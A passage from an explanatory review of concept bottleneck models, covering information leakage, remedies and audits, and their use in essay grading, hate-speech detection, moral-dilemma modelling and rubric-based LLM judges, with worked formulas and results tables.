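To estimate leakage, researchers train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then compare their log losses. The paper tested this method mainly on artificial data with a known source of extra information. The estimates generally fell as that information decreased, but they depended on the type of classifier, and a few were negative even though leakage cannot be below zero.

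Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores that developers can compute for each concept. The concepts-task score measures how much more the predicted value of concept *i* reveals about the label than the true value does:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; *Y*) − I(*C*ᵢ; *Y*)] / H(*Y*))

The interconcept score makes the same comparison for two concepts, *i* and *j*:

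ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ) / √(H(Ĉᵢ) H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(*C*ᵢ; *C*ⱼ) / √(H(*C*ᵢ) H(*C*ⱼ)))

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose the forum receives another 100 comments, all harmless and without slurs, so 70 of 200 now break the rule. H(*Y*) is then 0.93 bits. The true slur value supplies 0.49 bits and the leaky value supplies all 0.93, so the concepts-task score is 0.47. The interconcept score would rise if, for example, the values for "threat" and "attacks a person" moved together more closely than real threats and attacks do.

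Parisini and colleagues then compared two models that predicted essentially every concept and label correctly on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. The models differed only in λ, the weight on concept errors during training, which was 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, the first model still made almost no mistakes, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33 percent. The second model had already scored higher for leakage.

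Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with the accuracy that models lost in this way, with coefficients between 0.49 and 0.84. The correlation was weakest on photographs of skin lesions. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, correlated less well with the loss on all eight datasets. It was also above zero for independently trained models with yes-or-no concepts, although Parisini and colleagues regard these models as free of leakage by construction.

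Leakage increased when λ was low or when a concept's value could hold more than a yes or no. Removing concepts from the list increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, as Havasi and colleagues' account predicts. A linear second stage increased it in 7 of 9 comparisons when the label was not a linear function of the concepts. This is a problem for the strict view, because designers choose a linear map to make the model readable. When swearing matters only alongside an attack, as in the earlier example, training may encode that interaction in the concept values because the linear stage can't represent it. The values may then not mean what their names say, even if the list of concepts is complete and the weights are easy to read.

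Raising λ reduced leakage but never removed it. Above a λ of about 10, some models failed to learn the task properly. On one artificial dataset, only three of five training runs reached 90 percent accuracy.

Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector, which carries extra information by design. Parisini and colleagues found that more training on the concepts made each vector contain more information about the other concepts as well as its own. On two of five datasets, the vector for a concept's true state also contained more information about the label than the vector for its false state. An accurate correction selects the vector for the true state, so it can improve the decision just by adding information about the label. Such a model can therefore respond well to corrections even if it relies heavily on leakage.

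### When any list of names will do

In some recent models with two linear stages, the concept names have almost no effect on the decision. Tapli and colleagues showed this by using random strings as concept names. Terms from Roman law also gave more than 85 percent accuracy on their 100 classes of photographs.

Let *W*c be the matrix that turns the input's features into concept values, and *W* the weights of the best direct classifier. If *W*c is invertible, the second stage can use the weights *W* *W*c⁻¹, which makes the two stages together equal to the direct classifier.

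For example, suppose that a comment has two features, hostility *h* and quotation *q*, and that the ideal removal score is 2*h* − *q*. Two arbitrary concepts have the values *h* + *q* and *h* − *q*. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 recover the ideal score:

0.5 × (*h* + *q*) + 1.5 × (*h* − *q*) = 2*h* − *q*

The developers could call these concepts "jurisprudence" and "record" without changing any decisions. A list with fewer concepts than features would lose some information, but many recent lists contain hundreds or thousands of concepts.

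Park tested for this by shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that a picture of a truck might have the concept labels of a rose. A model that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 1 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An ordinary model with yes-or-no concepts scored 1 percent, and so did Park's own model. The label-free system of Oikarinen and colleagues scored 65.3 percent, about the same as with the right labels, though Park had to switch off a filter in that system that would have rejected all the shuffled concepts.

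The filter doesn't solve the problem when the concepts are relevant. With the correct labels, the label-free system's accuracy fell from 64.8 to 61.2 percent after 50 accurate corrections per image. The same number of corrections raised the accuracy of Park's model from 65.5 to 67.5 percent.

Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to screen a concept list before training. For each image, they compute the entropy of the concept scores, which is lower when a few concepts stand out than when all score about equally. With the 100 highest-scoring concepts per image, entropy can be at most 4.61. It averaged 3.66 for relevant concepts, 4.50 for concepts from Roman law and 4.57 for random strings. A check like this can rule out a bad list, but it can't show that a trained model uses the concepts in a good one.

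### Corrections on unfamiliar inputs

Extra information can also make corrections less effective when an input differs from the training data. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding random noise to bird photographs and then supplying the correct concept values. Once every concept was corrected, an ordinary concept bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. Each correction had replaced a value with a fixed number, so nothing from the noisy image reached the second stage.

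A concept embedding model remained significantly less accurate on the noisy photographs even after every concept was corrected, because the network computes its vectors from the noisy image. The same might happen on the forum when users misspell slurs to get past the detector. After a moderator marks the slur as present, an embedding model still uses a vector computed from the misspelling, whereas a strict model treats the comment like any other that contains a slur.

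*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* proposes a minimum standard for such cases. Once a person has supplied some concept values, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that sees only those values. To get closer to this, the paper introduces MixCEM, which gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors, one for present and one for absent. It adds to each a part computed from the input, which shrinks as the detector becomes less certain:

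concept vector = fixed vector + (1 − H(*p*)) × input-specific vector

Here *p* is the predicted probability of the concept. The model keeps 92 percent of the input-specific part when *p* is 0.99, but only 3 percent when *p* is 0.60. MixCEM improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. The design relies on unfamiliar inputs making the detector less certain, as they did for the noisy birds. If the detector is confidently wrong about a new spelling, the model still keeps almost all of the input-specific part.

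### What the remedies cost

Yes-or-no values limit leakage because they exclude numbers like 0.60. Independent training limits it because the second stage never learns to use anything hidden in the predicted values. Galliamov and colleagues tested all the combinations on photographs of birds and of animals. The table gives the percentage of photographs that each model identified correctly.

| Training | Concept values | Birds | Animals |
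|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Probabilities | 70.8 | 87.6 |
| Joint | Yes or no | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| Independent | Probabilities | 63.9 | 85.2 |
| Independent | Yes or no | 64.4 | 83.6 |

The combination most open to leakage is also the most accurate, by 5.8 points on birds and 2.3 on animals. Some of this advantage may not come from leakage, because a probability can also convey uncertainty about a concept. On animals, probabilities improved accuracy even under independent training.

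Park found a much smaller loss of accuracy from using yes-or-no values instead of probabilities. Among jointly trained models, the one with probabilities identified 67.5 percent of birds and the one with yes-or-no values identified 67.3 percent. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 39.3 and 38.0 percent. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no values, but it accounts for which concepts tend to occur together, and it identified 72.4 percent of birds. Better models of how concepts are related may therefore make up for the accuracy lost by using yes-or-no values.

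A third approach keeps graded values but penalises any extra information in them. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training only requires each concept's unit to predict that concept, which a unit encoding the entire image could do. Their "minimal" models also require the concept to predict the unit's value. For a yes-or-no concept, the target value is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. If the concept is "contains a slur", abuse containing a slur and a quotation of one have the same target, so any difference between their values adds to the loss.

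The penalty pushes I(Ĉᵢ; *X*|*C*ᵢ) towards zero, where *X* is the input. This is stricter than the definition of leakage above, since it counts all extra information about the input, even information unrelated to the label.

In the next table, "unlisted information" measures how much the model's concept units reveal about relevant features that are not on the list. It is the share of the uncertainty about those features that the units remove, beyond what the true concepts would remove. All figures are percentages.

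| Task | Unlisted information, ordinary model | Unlisted information, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes in generated scenes | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Shapes held by a robot arm | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Birds | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| Animals | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

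The first row is an extreme case of misleading concepts. The task was to identify an object's shape from four options, and the only concepts were its colour and size. These are almost no help in predicting shape, and a model limited to them did little better than guessing. The ordinary bottleneck was right every time, so its values for colour and size must have also encoded the shape.

A weaker penalty reduced the unlisted information in this task from 18.1 to 2.5 percent, but accuracy stayed at 100 percent. The concept values still revealed the shape, but the measure covered only the colours of the floor and walls. A low leakage score of this kind is good evidence only about the features researchers tested.

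On photographs, even the strong penalty left much of the unlisted information in place, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is hard when images vary a lot. They don't regard the lost accuracy as a fault, because that accuracy depended on information outside the named concepts. On a forum, though, the same loss could mean that the model removes quotations it used to keep.

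Galliamov and colleagues report that their information penalty raised accuracy on birds by about 2 points for the jointly trained model with probabilities and by almost 5 for the independently trained model with yes-or-no values. It made little difference on animals. Their training objective rewards the information that predicted concepts carry about the label and penalises the information they carry about the input, with the penalty weighted by 0.5. One leaked bit about the label therefore adds 1 to the reward and only 0.5 to the penalty, so leakage can improve the objective.

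Their evidence that leakage fell is also weak. It comes from the Oracle Impurity Score and the related Niche Impurity Score. Parisini and colleagues found that the Niche score was high even for models that cannot leak, and tended to be lower for models that leaked more. Some of the added accuracy may therefore come from leakage that these scores don't detect.

### What an auditor can check

A leaky model can still be a strict bottleneck, so an auditor also has to know what information the concept values can hold. The table compares an independently trained bottleneck with yes-or-no values, a bottleneck with leaky values, and a model with a side channel. It assumes the auditor can read the comments, see the concept values and recompute decisions.

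| Question | Yes-or-no bottleneck | Leaky bottleneck | Side channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the displayed concepts right? | Can check against the comment | Can check, but only after rounding | Can check against the comment |
| What would the model decide if one concept were different? | Can compute | Can compute, but the new value also erases leaked information | Can compute, but the side channel may keep its old content |
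| Do comments with the same displayed concepts get the same decision? | Always | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| How much does the decision depend on unnamed information? | Only through wrong concept values, which the auditor can find | Can estimate with unrounded values and annotated test comments | Can measure by fixing the side channel, if the concept values don't leak |
| What is the unnamed information? | Has to look for patterns in the errors | Has to infer it from examples | Has to infer it from examples |
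| Did the detector respond to the concept itself? | Can't tell from the value | Can't tell from the value | Can't tell from the value |

The problem in the last row affects every design. Sinha and Zhang describe an experiment in which models still output values for a concept after researchers covered the part of the image that contained it. A threat detector might likewise respond to any mention of weapons. An auditor who can submit new comments could test this by removing the threat from a comment but keeping the mention of a weapon.

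An auditor who has the unrounded values can examine a leaky model in two ways. The auditor could sort all comments that contain a slur by value and read the ones near 0.60. If most of them turned out to be quotations, the developers could add quotation as a separate concept. The auditor could also round every value and count how many decisions change. In the example at the start of this section, rounding would change the verdict on every quotation from keep to remove. In a real model, some changes would come from doubt about whether a concept is present rather than from leakage, so the auditor would have to read those comments too. Neither test is possible if the screen shows only "slur: present".

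## Accuracy on essays, hate speech and moral choices

Several research groups have trained models that route normative tasks through concepts, and most report little or no loss of accuracy. This may be because the concepts contain nearly everything that matters to the verdict, because the concept values leak information not covered by their names, or because the direct model in the comparison is weak and easy to match.

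Each explanation can be tested. If the concepts are complete, human annotations of them should predict human verdicts well. If the model relies on leakage, replacing its predicted concept values with those annotations should make its decisions worse. If the comparison is weak, a direct model with the same underlying network and training labels should be more accurate than the bottleneck model.

### Grading essays on eight concepts

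*EssayCBM* (Chaudhary, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict bottleneck to grade argumentative essays. An encoder, a network that turns text into numbers, feeds eight classifiers that score thesis clarity, use of evidence, organisation and coherence, grammar, vocabulary, sentence variety, critical thinking, and fluency. Teachers can correct any score and see the new grade.

The table compares this design with direct grading for four encoders. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per grade and then averages those scores, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. All figures are percentages.

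| Encoder | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, eight concepts | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, eight concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.7 | 81.1 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| RoBERTa | 80.7 | 79.4 | 62.0 | 58.9 |
| GPT-2 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
| LSTM | 79.4 | 80.2 | 44.3 | 44.2 |

Accuracy rose for three of the four encoders, but macro-F1 fell for three of the four, so the concepts may hurt performance on rare grades. The differences are tiny. The BERT accuracies exactly match 184 and 185 correct grades out of 228, and the RoBERTa accuracies match 184 and 181. If the test set was that size, BERT graded one more essay correctly with the concepts, and RoBERTa graded three fewer.

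The design could also allow considerable leakage. Chaudhary and colleagues trained the two stages jointly and used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the concepts. Gemini was given the whole essay when it scored each concept, so the essay's overall quality may have raised all eight scores. An elegant essay with a vague thesis might then get a high score for thesis clarity. The eight scores would predict the grade well partly because each one already reflected the quality of the whole essay.

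Chaudhary and colleagues did not compare the system's concept scores with teachers' scores, leaving that to future work. Until someone does, it is unclear how to interpret a teacher's correction, because a teacher's 3 for critical thinking may not mean the same thing as a 3 from Gemini.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *REC-CBM*, from the same group, changed the training. They train the concept detectors on concept labels only, freeze them, and then fit the second stage, so the grades can no longer reshape the concept values. They also treat each predicted concept score as a noisy measurement. For a single concept, the correction is

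corrected score = predicted score / (1 + ω × σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise and ω is how strongly the model expects scores to lie near zero. If ω is 1 and σ² is 0.25, a score of 0.75 becomes 0.60. With several concepts, the correction also uses the connections between them, so a low score for organisation can pull down the score for coherence.

Zhao and colleagues report that their model grades short answers, essays and reading-comprehension answers better than both black-box models and other transparent models. The correction and the stage after it are both linear, and two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so a model without the correction could in principle learn the same grades. The correction may still help in training, because a penalty keeps the corrected scores close to the annotations.

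### How well human trait scores predict the overall score

A direct test of completeness requires human scores for both the concepts and the essay. *ICLE++* (Li and Ng, 2024) provides both for 1,006 persuasive essays by university students learning English. Two annotators scored each essay on ten traits, such as persuasiveness, organisation and vocabulary, and gave it an overall score. All scores run from 1 to 4 in half-point steps, and the annotators settled their differences by discussion.

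Essay researchers usually measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, or QWK:

QWK = 1 − (average squared disagreement / average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A linear model given only the ten trait scores assigned by humans, without the essay, predicted the overall score with a QWK of 0.82. On essay questions that were not in its training data, it reached 0.87. The QWK between the two annotators' overall scores was 0.81. By this measure, the ten traits capture nearly all the information needed to predict the overall score.

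A serious reservation about this result is that Li and Ng told the annotators to score the ten traits before the overall score. The overall score is therefore not a holistic judgment, and annotators may have chosen it to fit the trait scores they had just given. Teachers who only read the essay and grade it might give scores that the traits predict less well.

One example, an essay defending prisons, shows what a linear map can miss. It got 4 for thesis clarity, vocabulary and keeping to the question, 3.5 for most other traits, 3 for organisation, 2.5 for development and 2 for persuasiveness. Li and Ng published the weights of a linear model fitted to the whole collection. The largest are 0.26 for persuasiveness and 0.19 for development, and the smallest is 0.05 for thesis clarity. These weights give the essay 3.03, but the annotators gave it 2.5, explaining that its support was unpersuasive,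 its ideas were underdeveloped, and good vocabulary could not make up for that. In the weighted sum, a high vocabulary score always offsets some of the effect of low scores on other traits. Capping the overall score at half a point above persuasiveness would give 2.5, but a linear map cannot represent that rule.

The larger problem is detecting the traits. Li and Ng tested essay-scoring models from 2020 to 2023 and found that the models' agreement with human trait scores was between 0.04 and 0.40. Among the models that predicted the overall score directly, the best reached an agreement of 0.40 on that score. When Li and Ng extended that model to predict traits as well, its agreement on the overall score fell to 0.28, while another model's rose from 0.31 to 0.34. None of these models was a strict bottleneck, because each could still use the essay itself to predict the overall score. Newer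 language models may detect the traits much better, but in the models Li and Ng tested, the loss came from predicting the traits and not from the list of traits, much as it did for the short list of bird concepts.

Even human raters agree less on an essay's individual traits than on its overall score. In Li and Ng's collection, agreement was between 0.66 and 0.72 on individual traits, compared with 0.81 on the overall score. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for 951 essays by Chinese primary school pupils. Two experts agreed at 0.57 on the overall score and at an average of 0.41 on 34 finer traits. In Koh and colleagues' analysis, a bottleneck helps most when people can annotate the concepts more reliably than the label, which is the opposite of the case with these essays.

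The grading system that Yang, Lee and colleagues built reflects this difficulty. It writes feedback on the traits before giving any scores, and its judgments tend to drift as the feedback gets longer. To reduce this drift, they give it a rough score for the whole essay from a separate BERT model, so it already has a direct judgment when it assesses the traits.

A concept model and a direct model can also be equally accurate just because both respond to essay length, which predicts much of the score in some collections. In ASAP, the collection researchers use to test most essay-scoring models, the number of different words in an essay correlates at 0.69 with its score. For one of the eight questions, length in characters correlates at 0.82 with the score. Most of the essays in Li and Ng's collection are between 500 and 600 words long, and no simple feature of this kind correlates above 0.31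 with the score. The direct model that reached 0.40 there reached 0.76 on ASAP.

### Describing hate speech with adjectives

The hate-speech model in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* uses adjectives as concepts. Social scientists compiled the list, which includes "derogatory", "degrading" and "prejudiced". For each adjective, the system prompts the language model Llama 3.1 to say whether it describes the text. The concept value is the probability that the answer begins with "yes". A small network then scales each value by a factor that depends on all the others and turns the results into a decision, so "derogatory" could count for less in a text that is also humorous.

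The next table gives macro-F1 on five datasets. The second column of scores is for a version that combines the adjectives with text features from XLM-RoBERTa-base. The third is for a larger XLM-RoBERTa fine-tuned to classify the text directly.

| Task | Adjectives | Adjectives and text | Direct model | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts in German | 0.781 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.718 |
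| Open or covert trolling | 0.693 | 0.685 | 0.680 | 0.640 |
| Hate, neutral or counter speech on Reddit | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.572 | 0.610 |
| Seven types of reply to hate speech | 0.630 | 0.714 | 0.746 | 0.620 |
| Counter speech on YouTube | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.781 | 0.717 |
| Average | 0.685 | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.661 |

The adjectives and the direct model each beat the best published result on four of the five datasets, which mostly shows that the published results were easy to beat. The adjectives did better than the direct model on two datasets and worse on three, and the average gap was 2.8 points.

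The adjectives lost most on sorting replies into types, such as giving facts, asking a question or pointing out hypocrisy. Adjectives describe a reply's tone better than its function, and adding text features recovered 8.4 points. Adding them made results slightly worse on the first three tasks in the table, and the average gain was 1.1 points. The paper's headline gain of 1.8 percent comes from the opposite comparison, adding the adjectives to XLM-RoBERTa-base. The same adjectives can therefore be nearly sufficient for recognising hostility but clearly incomplete for a different question about the same kind of text.

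The comparison with the direct model is not quite fair, because the two systems use different language models. Llama 3.1, which judges the adjectives, has 8 billion parameters, while the direct model has about 0.56 billion. When an older version of Llama judged the same adjectives, the average fell from 0.685 to 0.655, a loss about as large as the gap to the direct model. Using a stronger language model may therefore make up for some of the accuracy lost through the bottleneck. Llama 3.1 averaged only 0.42 when asked for the class directly, but it had not been trained on the task. The paper doesn't include a fine-tuned Llama 3.1, which would be a better comparison.

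Training on the task never changes Llama, so the labels cannot affect the adjective values. The values could still leak information because they are probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. Rounding them to yes or no, or collecting human annotations of the adjectives, would help test this.

Logistic regression, which gives each adjective a fixed weight for each class, averaged 0.670 with the same values. The more flexible second stage added only 1.5 points, so these datasets give little sign that adjectives often count for a class in one case and against it in another, as particularists describe. That may be because the adjectives are themselves evaluations. Whoever decides that a comment is degrading and prejudiced has nearly decided that it is hateful. Most of the normative judgment happens when Llama assigns the adjective values, and the readable stage adds up the results.

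Ranjbar and colleagues' system, which names its learned features only after training, detected toxic comments nearly as well as an ordinary language model. On a set of fine-grained emotion labels, it had a lower macro-F1 than the ordinary model, with especially large losses on rare emotions. The toxicity result doesn't show that a list of features written by people would be complete, because the system could learn whatever features the task required.

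### Finding missing concepts in moral choices

The Moral Machine is an online experiment in which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill when it cannot save everyone. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15.2 million of these decisions to develop a method for finding the features that a readable model lacks. They described an earlier version of the method in *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, which added six features to a readable model.

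In the dilemmas they chose, an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The readable model gives every type of character a value, such as one for a girl and another for a dog. A group's value is the sum of its members' values, minus a penalty if the group is crossing illegally and another if the car has to swerve to save it. The probability of saving the group on the left is

1 / (1 + e^(−(value of left group − value of right group)))

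which is the same formula as in the forum example. This model predicted 75.6 percent of decisions. A neural network with the same information predicted 76.8 percent.

To close the gap, Agrawal and colleagues repeated a loop:

1. Train a network on a large number of human verdicts, with no theory about what matters.
2. Fit the readable model to the same verdicts.
3. Sort the cases by how far apart the two models' predictions are.
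4. Read the cases at the top and look for something that they share.
5. Turn it into a named feature, add it to the readable model, refit, and return to step 3. Stop when the two models are about equally accurate.
6. Test the new features in an experiment with new participants.

In one case from the earlier version, the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally, while a cat crosses legally on the other side. About 78 percent of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80 percent, but the readable model predicted 41 percent because its penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. Other cases near the top of the list also set one person against one animal, so the researchers added a feature for dilemmas between humans and animals that favours the humans regardless of the crossing signal.

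Step 3 compares the readable model with the network and not with the human data because the data are noisy. If the noise is random,

average squared error against the data = average squared error against the truth + variance of the noise

The noise matters most for the largest errors, which are the ones a researcher reads. Suppose people are evenly split on 10,000 dilemmas and 100 people answer each one. By chance, the most extreme result would be about 20 points from 50 percent. Someone who looked for the biggest errors would mainly find these chance results. Comparing a readable model with the network works better once the network's own errors are smaller than the noise. In the earlier version, the network overtook the readable models only at around 100,000 decisions, so the loop needs a lot of data.

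The largest gap between prediction and data came from a case of this kind. Participants had to choose between killing a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive or killing a dog and three cats, and 99.4 percent of the 649 participants apparently chose to kill the humans. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11 and 26 percent did. The readable model had predicted 12 percent and the network 17 percent, so the data for this case were probably wrong and gave no reason to revise the readable model.

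The first round raised accuracy to 76.0 percent and the fourth to 76.8 percent, matching the network. By then the model included combinations of three conditions, such as a car heading for humans who are crossing illegally when the alternative is to hit animals. Each of these features has a name, but a long list of them is harder to read than the original model.

Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings in preregistered experiments, recording their predictions beforehand. In one, participants chose whether to save a person or a dog, and they saved criminals 11 to 28 percent less often than other people in all 18 comparisons. In another, participants held illegal crossing less against a group of children than against a child with an adult. Three of the four differences the researchers had predicted were statistically significant, and seven of the eight comparisons they had expected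 to show no difference showed none. All eight predictions in the last experiment were correct.

This work isolates the second stage of a concept model. The researchers gave both models a full description of each dilemma, so the basic facts were complete and no detector could make mistakes or leak information. The entire gap between the models came from how the readable model combined those facts. The gap was only 1.2 points, but the readable model was badly wrong about particular kinds of dilemma.

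On a forum, where the network would read the full comments, the same loop could also find facts missing from the list. Developers would then have to build a detector for each new fact and add a weight for it. The loop cannot find anything the network has also missed, and it can turn up shortcuts. Agrawal and colleagues mention a medical imaging network that had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. Because a person names each new feature, that person can refuse to add such a shortcut.

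### Predicting moral verdicts from context

In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) present COMETH, a system that finds its features automatically. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, such as stealing or euthanasia. Each of 101 participants judged 50 scenarios by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support", so each scenario got about 17 answers.

For each action, COMETH groups the scenarios that got similar answers. A language model reads the groups and proposes five features for each group, such as "late at night". Its instructions forbid moral terms such as "unfair". The language model then marks which features each scenario has. COMETH learns weights that predict a scenario's group from these features, and gives the most common answer in that group as its verdict.

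COMETH matched the majority of participants in about 60 percent of scenarios, while language models that judged the scenarios directly matched the majority in about 30 percent. The 30 percent figure appears to count replies in the wrong format as mistakes. One of the three language models gave no usable answer in 20 to 55 percent of scenarios, depending on the instructions. Qwen, the largest, always gave a usable answer. It matched the majority in 44 to 46 percent of scenarios when it judged them directly and in 57 to 63 percent as part of COMETH.

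Even this advantage is inconsistent. The table shows Qwen's results for each action as percentages, with ranges across the instructions that Morlat and colleagues tried.

| Action | Direct judgment | COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24 | 62–76 |
| Stealing | 30–36 | 76–82 |
| Killing to protect | 54 | 90–92 |
| Illegal protest | 58–68 | 52–56 |
| Lying to support someone | 56–60 | 30–40 |
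| Lying for self-interest | 42–46 | 26–36 |

COMETH was much better on three actions and worse on the other three. It had also learned from the participants' answers, which the direct model never saw. If most participants supported euthanasia and Qwen usually didn't answer in favor of it, a system could become much more accurate just by learning the most common answer for that action. When Morlat and colleagues removed the learned weights, the features matched the majority in only 17 to 40 percent of scenarios. A fair comparison would give the direct model the same human answers to learn from.

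The list of features may also have leaked information about the verdicts. Morlat and colleagues tested the weights on scenarios held out of training, but the language model seems to have seen all the scenarios, already grouped by the human answers, when it proposed the features. For stealing, its 25 features include "firewood from neighbor", "toys from peers" and "water from enemies". With only 50 scenarios, features this narrow may identify individual ones. The choice of features can then reveal part of the answer, even if each feature's value is accurate and contains nothing beyond what the feature's name describes.

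Morlat and colleagues also tried features they had assigned by hand when they wrote the scenarios. Predictions from these features matched the majority judgment in 94 percent of the protest scenarios and 90 percent of the euthanasia scenarios, but in only 44 percent of those about killing to protect and 20 percent of those about lying for self-interest. Knowing which details varied between scenarios was evidently not enough to predict how people would judge them.

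### Which studies can tell the explanations apart

The table applies the three checks to the main studies.

| Study | Are the concepts complete? | Could information leak? | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and colleagues, essays | Unknown, since there are no human concept scores | Yes, through joint training and Gemini's labels | Same encoders, but all from 2019 or earlier |
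| *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, hate speech | Clearly not for types of reply | Yes, through graded values | No, the language models differ |
| Li and Ng, human trait scores | Nearly, but annotators scored the traits first | Not from a detector, though annotators may have fitted the scores to each other | Yes, against agreement between annotators |
| Agrawal and colleagues, moral dilemmas | Yes for the basic facts, by design | No, the researchers supplied the facts | Yes, same facts and decisions |
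| Morlat and colleagues, moral scenarios | Not with either list of features | Yes, through the choice of features | No, the direct model had no training on the verdicts |

Only Li and Ng's test with human trait scores and the work of Agrawal and colleagues separate the quality of the concepts from leakage, because their second stage received values that no network had predicted. For the same reason, they cannot show how a complete system would perform when it has to detect the concepts in a text.

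Li and Ng's essays could support a fuller test. A new group of teachers would give each essay an overall grade without scoring any traits. Researchers would then train a direct model and an independent bottleneck on the same current language model, and run the bottleneck's second stage on the human trait scores as well. If the human scores predicted the new grades well and the bottleneck did not, the errors would come from the trait detectors. If the bottleneck did better with its own predicted traits than with the human scores, it would probably be using leaked information, although noise in the human scores could have the same effect. If the direct model clearly beat even a flexible second stage that used the human scores, the teachers would be responding to something the ten traits leave out.

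## Scoring by criteria or as a whole in language-model judges and reward models

A general-purpose language model can now grade essays using a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, so no one has to train a model for the purpose. Researchers call a language model used this way an LLM judge. Developers also use LLM judges to grade chatbot answers, both in tests and during training.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) distinguishes two ways to get a single score from a rubric. In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion separately and a formula combines the results. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria and gives one overall score.

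Explicit aggregation has the form of a concept bottleneck. The criteria are the concepts, and the formula is the concept-to-label map. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for yes-or-no criteria:

score = sum of the weights of the criteria that the answer meets / sum of all positive weights

Criteria for things to avoid have negative weights, and the formula limits scores to between 0 and 1. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 2 for explaining possible causes, 2 for listing questions to ask a doctor, and 1 for a calm tone. An answer that only tells the user to call an ambulance scores 5/10, the same as an answer that does everything else but never mentions the ambulance.

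Although the formula uses only the judge's answers, the judge reads the whole text each time it answers, so a good impression on one criterion can raise its scores on the others. Researchers on grading call this a halo effect. It is a form of leakage, because a score for grammar then also contains information about the argument. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied judges that scored Brazilian practice essays on five competencies. He measured the halo effect by how strongly a judge's five scores still moved together after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's harshness. For six low-cost judges, the median was 0.31 when one request covered all five competencies and 0.16 when each competency had its own request. People show the effect too, and in a matched comparison on other essays, no judge showed more of it than the more affected of two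 trained human raters.

How harshly judges graded the same essays also depended on whether they gave five competency scores or one overall score. A judge's average differed by as much as 0.79 standard deviations between the two formats, but some judges were harsher with five scores and others with one. By contrast, participants in Balagopalan and colleagues' study found more violations under all four codes when they answered factual questions.

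### Which ratings agree with which

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested whether scoring separate criteria makes language-model judges agree more with people. They used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are now fairly old.

Their measure was Kendall's tau, which compares how two raters order the same items. It takes every pair of items and counts the pairs that both raters put in the same order (*C*) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders (*D*). Without ties,

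τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

Ten essays make 45 pairs, so two raters who agree on the order of 36 pairs and disagree on the other 9 have a tau of (36 − 9)/45 = 0.6. A tau of 1 means the raters put the essays in the same order, and 0 means their two orders are unrelated. Huynh and colleagues used a version with a larger denominator when there are ties.

One of Huynh and colleagues' two tasks was to judge how well language models had followed instructions. The dataset contained 50 instructions with five responses each. Three experts and both judges gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether every chapter in a list had a description. The researchers turned the answers into one score by taking the share that were yes.

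| Ratings compared | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| People's overall scores and the judge's overall scores | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| People's yes-or-no answers and the judge's, all questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| People's yes-or-no answers and the judge's, one request per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| People's overall scores and the judge's share of yes answers, all questions in one request | 0.34 | 0.183 |
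| People's overall scores and the judge's share of yes answers, one request per question | 0.474 | 0.421 |

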